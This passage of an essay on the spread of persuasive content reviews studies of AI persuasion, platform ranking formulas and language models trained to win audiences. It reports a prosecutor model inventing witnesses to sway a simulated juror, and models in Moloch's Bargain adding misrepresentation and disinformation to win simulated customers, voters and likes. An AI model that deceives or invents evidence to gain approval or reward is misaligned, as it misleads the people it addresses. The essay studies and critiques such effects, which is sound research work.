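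The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps partly because it counted whether a strategy appeared in a game, not how often. A prosecutor who had invented one witness could invent five more without increasing the penalty. The juror and the auditor were also copies of the same model, so a false claim subtle enough to convince the juror could well have escaped the auditor.

### Persuading without falsehoods

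A persuader arguing for an accurate view has plenty of true claims to use. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in which they followed participants for two months after a conversation. It is good evidence that a chatbot can change entrenched beliefs by arguing for the more accurate view. But a 2026 paper that Costello co-wrote found that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Optimising for belief change can therefore lead people to more accurate beliefs, but it doesn't reliably do so.

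Most of the change fades over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their 2026 study again that September, typically about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A shift that lasts a month gives people time to pass a claim on, so the later fading matters less for spread than for an election a year away.

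Persuasion can also mislead without false statements. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained models in a framework economists call Bayesian persuasion, where the persuader chooses what information to reveal and the reader draws rational conclusions. Suppose one house in five has a sound roof, and buyers make an offer only if they think the chance of a sound roof is at least 50%. An agent who reveals nothing gets no offers, and one who reveals everything gets offers on 20% of houses. If the agent instead always publishes the result of a lenient test that all sound roofs and a quarter of unsound ones pass, 40% of houses pass. Half of those have sound roofs, so buyers who fully understand the test make offers on every house that passes.

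The agent doubles the number of offers without lying, but the buyers' average belief stays at 20%, because their belief rises to 50% for the houses that pass and drops to zero for the rest. A persuader rewarded for the average shift would therefore gain nothing from readers as careful as these buyers. The juror in the Old Bailey game moved from 0.1 to 0.96 on average, so either its starting belief was much too low or it wasn't allowing for the prosecutor's motives.

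Cheng and You found that even a model with three billion parameters became much more persuasive after reinforcement learning. Their theory assumes honest disclosure, but their reward depended only on the simulated reader's final position, so a model could also have earned it by inventing evidence.

### When the more persuasive text spreads less

These experiments recruited and paid participants, which provided exposure and much of the retention, and none of them measured onward transmission. A text can therefore be the most persuasive in every experiment and still have a lower R than a less persuasive text.

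Take the invented article from the start, with E = 20, K = 0.5, C = 0.1 and T = 0.8. Suppose an optimiser for belief change rewrites it with three times as many claims. Readers who finish are more than twice as likely to accept the conclusion, but fewer readers finish, and those who finish have slightly more trouble passing the argument on.

| | Original | Rewritten for belief |
|---|---|---|
| E | 20 | 20 |
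| K | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| T | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Convinced, out of 100 recruits who read to the end | 10 | 22 |
| Convinced after 1,000 initial shares | 5,000 | about 2,300 |

In an experiment with recruited readers, the new version would be more than twice as persuasive, but once released it would convince fewer than half as many people. With these values of C and T, the new version raises R only if K stays above about 0.26.

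Dense argument may not drive readers away. In the 2026 study, people talked to the unrestricted AI for as many turns as to the one held to human speed and length, and they enjoyed the unrestricted one more. Participants in 2025 had to complete only two turns to be paid but averaged seven. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the psychologist Tom Stafford cites an interview in which Pennycook said people usually like it when a chatbot debunks their beliefs. This suggests that K may be high among people who have agreed to talk, but it doesn't show how many would agree.

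### Do people choose these conversations?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys in which a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video. The researchers then advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 typed at least one message and 73 (0.9%) typed at least two.

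Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements, but their assumptions favour the chatbot. They assumed that a chatbot works as well in the real world as in a survey, while a video has only 1% of its survey effect, the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave. At the experts' median of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. They acknowledge that their assumptions may overstate how well chatbots work outside surveys.

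An advertisement may be the wrong test of exposure, though, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without being recruited. A company that tuned such a chatbot to change beliefs would reach people who had come for help with something else.

For most other content, exposure probably matters more than persuasiveness. Ben Tappin, a co-author of all three Hackenburg papers described here, argues this in the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Under the log-additive rule, optimising for belief therefore targets a factor with little room to grow. Going from the average conversation in 2025 to the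 most persuasive conditions raised the shift in opinion by 69%, and a 41% fall in exposure would cancel that gain.

### From belief to action

In this research, the closest proxy for onward transmission is whether people act on what they have heard. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and e-mail address, and agree to receive updates. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the proportion who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

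As in the earlier work, the prompt telling the model to supply information about the issue changed attitudes more than most others did. But it raised petition signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight prompts tested. A prompt that let the model combine all the techniques raised signing by 23.7 points, and one that had people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

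Across conditions, effects on attitudes and effects on signing were essentially uncorrelated (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). But the experiments had only 15 and eight conditions respectively, so both results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. The claim that attitude and action are unrelated is therefore less secure than the finding that the best prompt for one was the worst for the other.

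If sharing works like signing, optimising for belief change would select a style that is good for C and relatively poor for T. Optimising the product of the factors might instead favour rousing existing supporters, who need no convincing and already have a reason to share. But sharing is more public than signing a petition, so a style may affect the two differently. A more direct test would be to ask participants a week later which of the chatbot's claims, if any, they had repeated to someone else. This would also show whether inaccurate claims spread as well as accurate ones.

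## Optimising several factors together: ranking formulas and trained language models

Most platforms predict several things a person might do with an item and combine the predictions into one score. If a platform multiplies the predictions, a prediction near zero for any action gives the item a low score. If it adds them, a high prediction for another action can make up for it.

### A literal product

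A shopper has to click on an item before buying it, so online shops have an obvious reason to multiply. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Entire Space Multi-Task Model*, described a system for Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Each time the site shows somebody an item, the system estimates

P(click and purchase) = P(click) × P(purchase, given a click)

In Taobao's logs, 8.95 billion showings led to 324 million clicks and 1.77 million purchases. People clicked on 3.6% of showings and bought after 0.55% of clicks, so there was about one purchase per 5,000 showings.

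The probability of a purchase after a click is hard to estimate. Earlier systems learned it only from people who had clicked, then applied it to everyone, including people unlike those who click. Purchases are also rare, so a system has few examples to learn from. Ma and colleagues trained one network to predict clicks and another to predict purchases after a click. They judged the second network only by the product of the two predictions, which they could check every time an item was shown. The networks also shared their descriptions of users and items, so the purchase network learned from the more plentiful click data.

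On the full logs, this made the system 2.3 percentage points more likely to score a showing that led to a purchase above one that didn't. The test used past data, so it didn't measure how many more purchases the site would get by ranking items this way.

A shop that ranks items by this product of factors has no reason to promote an item that everybody clicks on and nobody buys. But the last factor is the purchase, so the score doesn't include whether buyers tell their friends.

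### X's weighted sum

The social platform X, formerly Twitter, adds its predictions. In the version of its code released on 15 May 2026, a neural network predicts how likely a person is to respond to a post in various ways, and the final score is a weighted combination of these predictions, according to xAI's *X algorithm*. The documentation for an earlier version gives the formula:

score = sum of (weight × P(action)) over all actions

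PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists 15 predictions in the January 2026 release, including likes, replies, reposts, clicks, video views and dwell time. Negative responses, such as blocking the author or reporting the post, have negative weights.

What the formula rewards depends on its weights, and accounts of these differ. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a walk-through of the May code, found the formula but not the values of the weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an explainer that may describe a later version, counts about sixty predictions and lists a weight for each.

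In Twitter's 2023 ranking formula, a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the author responded to counted as much as 75 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. On the same scale, where a retweet counts as 1, a user reporting the tweet counted for about −369.

Clicks, dwell time and reposts correspond roughly to E, K and T. None of the listed actions corresponds to C, since a person can like, answer or repost a claim without believing it.

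### When the sum and the product disagree

Suppose a platform has three posts to rank, and people share a post only after opening, finishing and believing it. The weighted sum gives a weight of one to the proportion of viewers who open the post, one to the proportion who finish it and ten to the proportion who share it.

| Post | Open | Finish, of those who open | Believe, of those who finish | Share, of those who believe | Shares per 10,000 viewers | Weighted sum |
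|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teaser | 30% | 50% | 1% | 20% | 3 | 0.453 |
| news report | 15% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 72 | 0.312 |
| explainer | 10% | 80% | 50% | 25% | 100 | 0.280 |

The sum ranks the teaser first and the explainer last, while the product does the opposite. Hardly anybody believes the teaser, so it gets almost no shares, but in the sum it loses only the points for sharing and keeps all its points for being opened and finished.

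If sharing has a weight above about 30 points, the sum ranks the three posts in the same order as the product. If sharing were the only action weighted, the two rankings would always match, because the probability that a viewer shares a post already includes every earlier step. Facebook's 2018 change, which favoured comments and shares, moved its formula in this direction. But many people share links they haven't opened, so a heavy weight on sharing also favours posts that spread because of their headlines alone.

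A large negative weight can also make a sum behave more like a product. With the 2023 weights, a post loses 3.69 points if 1% of viewers report it, which is more than the 1.5 points it would gain if every viewer both liked and retweeted it.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined which tweets a formula of this kind selects. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They then asked each person about all the tweets in random order.

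The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | – | +0.24 |
| reader's opinion of political opponents | – | −0.17 |
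| reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so for politics, what kept people on the site differed from what they said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore reduce anger without exposing them to opposing views.

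That feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The survey didn't measure the tweets' accuracy. It also didn't include a feed ranked by a product of factors, so it can't show whether multiplying them would have selected calmer tweets.

### How creators respond

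Ranking also affects what people write, which a comparison of existing tweets can't capture. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled creators who compete for a platform's recommendation. Each chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of clickbait, g. In their main example,

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

benefit to the reader = q − g/t + α

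where γ is the cost of clickbait relative to quality and is less than one, t is the reader's tolerance of clickbait, and α is the benefit of an item made without any effort. The platform recommends the most engaging item that the reader wouldn't refuse, meaning one whose benefit is at least zero. The creator of that item earns one unit.

The score is therefore engagement multiplied by a factor that is one if the reader accepts the item and zero otherwise. Increasing engagement through clickbait takes less effort than through quality, so creators add clickbait until any more would make the reader refuse the item, and then have to improve the item before adding more. The items with the most clickbait therefore also have the highest quality. With t = 2 and α = 1, an item with two units of clickbait needs no quality to be accepted, one with three needs half a unit, and one with four needs a whole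 unit.

Readers don't necessarily gain from the higher quality. If clickbait is free to produce and all readers have the same tolerance for it, creators add so much that readers get no benefit. If the platform recommended acceptable items at random, creators would have no reason to add clickbait, and readers would get the benefit α. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when α is positive and readers are alike, engagement ranking always leaves readers worse off than random recommendations. When readers differ, either system can be better for them.

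In this model, making clickbait more expensive also lowers the average quality of what readers see. With two creators, t = 1 and α = 0, each unit of clickbait needs a unit of quality, and neither creator will spend more than the one unit a recommendation is worth. The average quality of recommended items is 0.67 if clickbait is free and 0.44 if it costs half as much as quality, because spending on clickbait leaves less for quality.

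Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would no longer spend effort working out how to game them. But in this example, readers gain nothing from the higher quality because the extra clickbait exactly offsets it.

Ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. If readers differ widely in tolerance, each creator targets one group, expects to win fewer readers and so invests less. The platform might then get more engagement by ranking for quality, although quality is hard to observe.

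These results assume that readers can judge an item before they read it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If readers discover a deception only after clicking, creators can get clicks without providing any quality.

To test the model, Immorlica and colleagues used the survey data from Milli and colleagues, measuring clickbait by the tweet author's anger and quality by the number of likes. The two measures had a weak positive correlation, 0.13 in the algorithm's feed and 0.09 among the newest tweets. This is poor evidence that clickbait and quality rise together, because anger may itself attract likes regardless of the tweet's quality.

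### Language models that compete for an audience

A language model can take the creator's place. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for customers, votes and likes. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's essay about competitions that make everyone worse off.

The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to these sources. For each source, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty characters who read both. Each character commented on the messages and then chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to "like". The paper's two sample characters come from the films *The Wizard of Oz* and *Galaxy Quest*.

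El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. Text feedback also trained the model to predict each character's comments, which can show which part of a message worked, while a vote applies only to the whole message.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new sources per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for rejection fine-tuning first, then for text feedback.

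| Task and model | Choices won by the trained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sales, Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% |
| sales, Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
| votes, Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% |
| votes, Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| likes, Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% |
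| likes, Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |

Deception rose in every case except Llama's social media posts, where it fell. Populist language in campaign speeches rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts also became slightly more common, though they stayed below 2%.

In one example, a trained model said a watch case was silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it gave a death toll of 80 when the article had reported at least 78.

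El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Participants preferred the pitch from the model trained with text feedback in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The significance test treats these choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 products, so the result is less certain than the test suggests. El and Zou didn't test the speeches or posts on people.

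### Small numbers behind large percentages

The paper's abstract reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. With 1,024 articles, that is about 49 posts with disinformation instead of 17. This rise is too large to be due to chance, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is only about three more pitches (27 instead of 23, after rounding) and could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, so could every other increase in the table except Qwen's on social media.

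El and Zou averaged three runs of the check on each model's messages. This shows how consistently GPT-4o labels the messages, but not how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

The abstract also combines figures from different models and methods. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales, from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0% rise in deception, from Llama with text feedback; with rejection fine-tuning, deception rose 5.7%. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes, from Llama, with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, from Qwen, whose gain in votes was only 2.4%. The abstract that El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same figures. A reader commenting on *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a Language Log post about the paper, complained of the figures' "spurious precision".

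The measure of disinformation is also narrow. It counts any figure missing from the source, so it would count a correct figure from the model's training data but not an invented quotation.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became better at winning. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't rise and encouragement of dangerous acts fell by 6%. El and Zou conclude that the effects on populism and misrepresentation are robust, while the others depend more on the audience.

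The experiment still provides some evidence that rewarding a model for winning an audience can make it less honest, even when its instructions forbid dishonesty. The evidence is strongest for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled with text feedback. But Llama's posts became more accurate and won more likes, so accuracy and popularity don't always conflict.

The rewards covered few of the steps by which a message spreads. Choosing a product or candidate is similar to conversion, and liking a post shows approval but not necessarily belief. Every character read both messages, so the models didn't have to attract clicks or keep anyone reading. Nobody passed a message on. The audience also couldn't see the sources, so it couldn't penalise invented claims that sounded plausible.

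### Learning from real posts

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, used real engagement to train Walter, a small model that writes posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. They collected posts that people had already written about such articles and scored each one as

9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes

They then subtracted the author's average score on recent posts with links, so that well-known authors didn't have an advantage. Walter earned a high reward if its draft closely resembled a successful post. Krishnan and Evans didn't publish its drafts to see how people would respond.

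In the first training run, Walter's drafts remained varied for about 80 steps. After 100 steps, all eight drafts in each batch were the same, with just the article's title and a link. The training method compares each draft with the others in its batch, so the model learns nothing from identical drafts. Krishnan and Evans added penalties for repetition, but these were so large at first that Walter began to copy its own instructions. Smaller penalties and more varied tasks helped.

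One example given of Walter's improvement is a post about the food-delivery company DoorDash buying its rival Deliveroo for $3.9 billion. The improved post compared the price to 3.9 billion cookies, but it also reversed the buyer and seller by saying that DoorDash was getting an offer from Deliveroo. The untrained model had made the same mistake. The reward did little to discourage it, because a post can resemble a successful one and still get the facts wrong.

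Krishnan and Evans leave a full evaluation for later work, so it isn't clear whether Walter's posts would get more reposts than those of an untrained model.

The rewards in the experiments described so far each cover only part of the chain.

| System | What the reward measured | Closest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's ad writer | predicted clicks | E |
| Chai's chatbots | predicted continuation of the conversation, or acceptance of the reply | K |
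| Old Bailey prosecutor | change in a simulated juror's belief | C |
| El and Zou's models | choices by simulated customers, voters and readers | C for sales and votes, approval for posts |
| Walter | resemblance to posts with many reposts, replies and likes | T, mixed with E |

None of these systems was rewarded for the further shares that its own text produced. A platform could probably use Taobao's method to build one that was. It would predict whether a person opens a post, whether they finish it and whether they then share it, and multiply the three predictions. It wouldn't need to measure belief, because the number of shares per finisher is already C × T. But it also couldn't distinguish a post that convinces many people but is shared by few of them from one that convinces few people but is shared by most of them.

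### The signature of a product optimiser

Content from a product optimiser should not have a factor near zero if that factor is reasonably easy to raise. The exception is content that people share without opening, which can spread even when K and C are close to zero.

Such content will probably also be moderately sensational, as in the earlier example where sensationalism raised exposure and lowered conversion. When tested on a single factor, it will therefore probably often lose to an item written for that factor, and an editor who ran only such tests would replace it.

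We should also expect just enough substance to keep readers and give them something to share. The creators in Immorlica and colleagues' model behave this way, adding quality only to stop readers from refusing the item. Clickbait articles are also shared less on Twitter, which suggests that a headline loses some of its spread when the article has too little substance. Akpinar and Berger's advertisements show that one item can do well on both sharing and persuasion, although nobody had optimised them for the product of the two factors.

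The Twitter feed that Milli and colleagues studied is a less direct comparison because it ranked tweets by a sum. The feed selected angrier political tweets than people wanted, as we would expect if strong reactions could make up for low approval. Whether ranking by a product would have led to less anger in the feed depends on how much anger increases sharing, which the survey didn't measure.

False details should survive where no stage of the chain penalises them enough. Suppose a false detail raises exposure by a fraction b, and a fraction n of readers notice it and therefore neither believe nor share the item. R is then multiplied by (1 + b) × (1 − n), so the falsehood pays if

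n < b / (1 + b)

If an invented detail brings in 25% more readers, a product optimiser keeps it unless at least one reader in five notices. A model trained on belief shift alone would gain nothing from the extra readers, but would still invent details that made its argument more convincing.

In the 2026 persuasion experiments, readers hardly noticed errors. If readers of ordinary posts are no better at noticing them, a system that optimises the product of the spread factors would keep almost any false detail that attracted readers.
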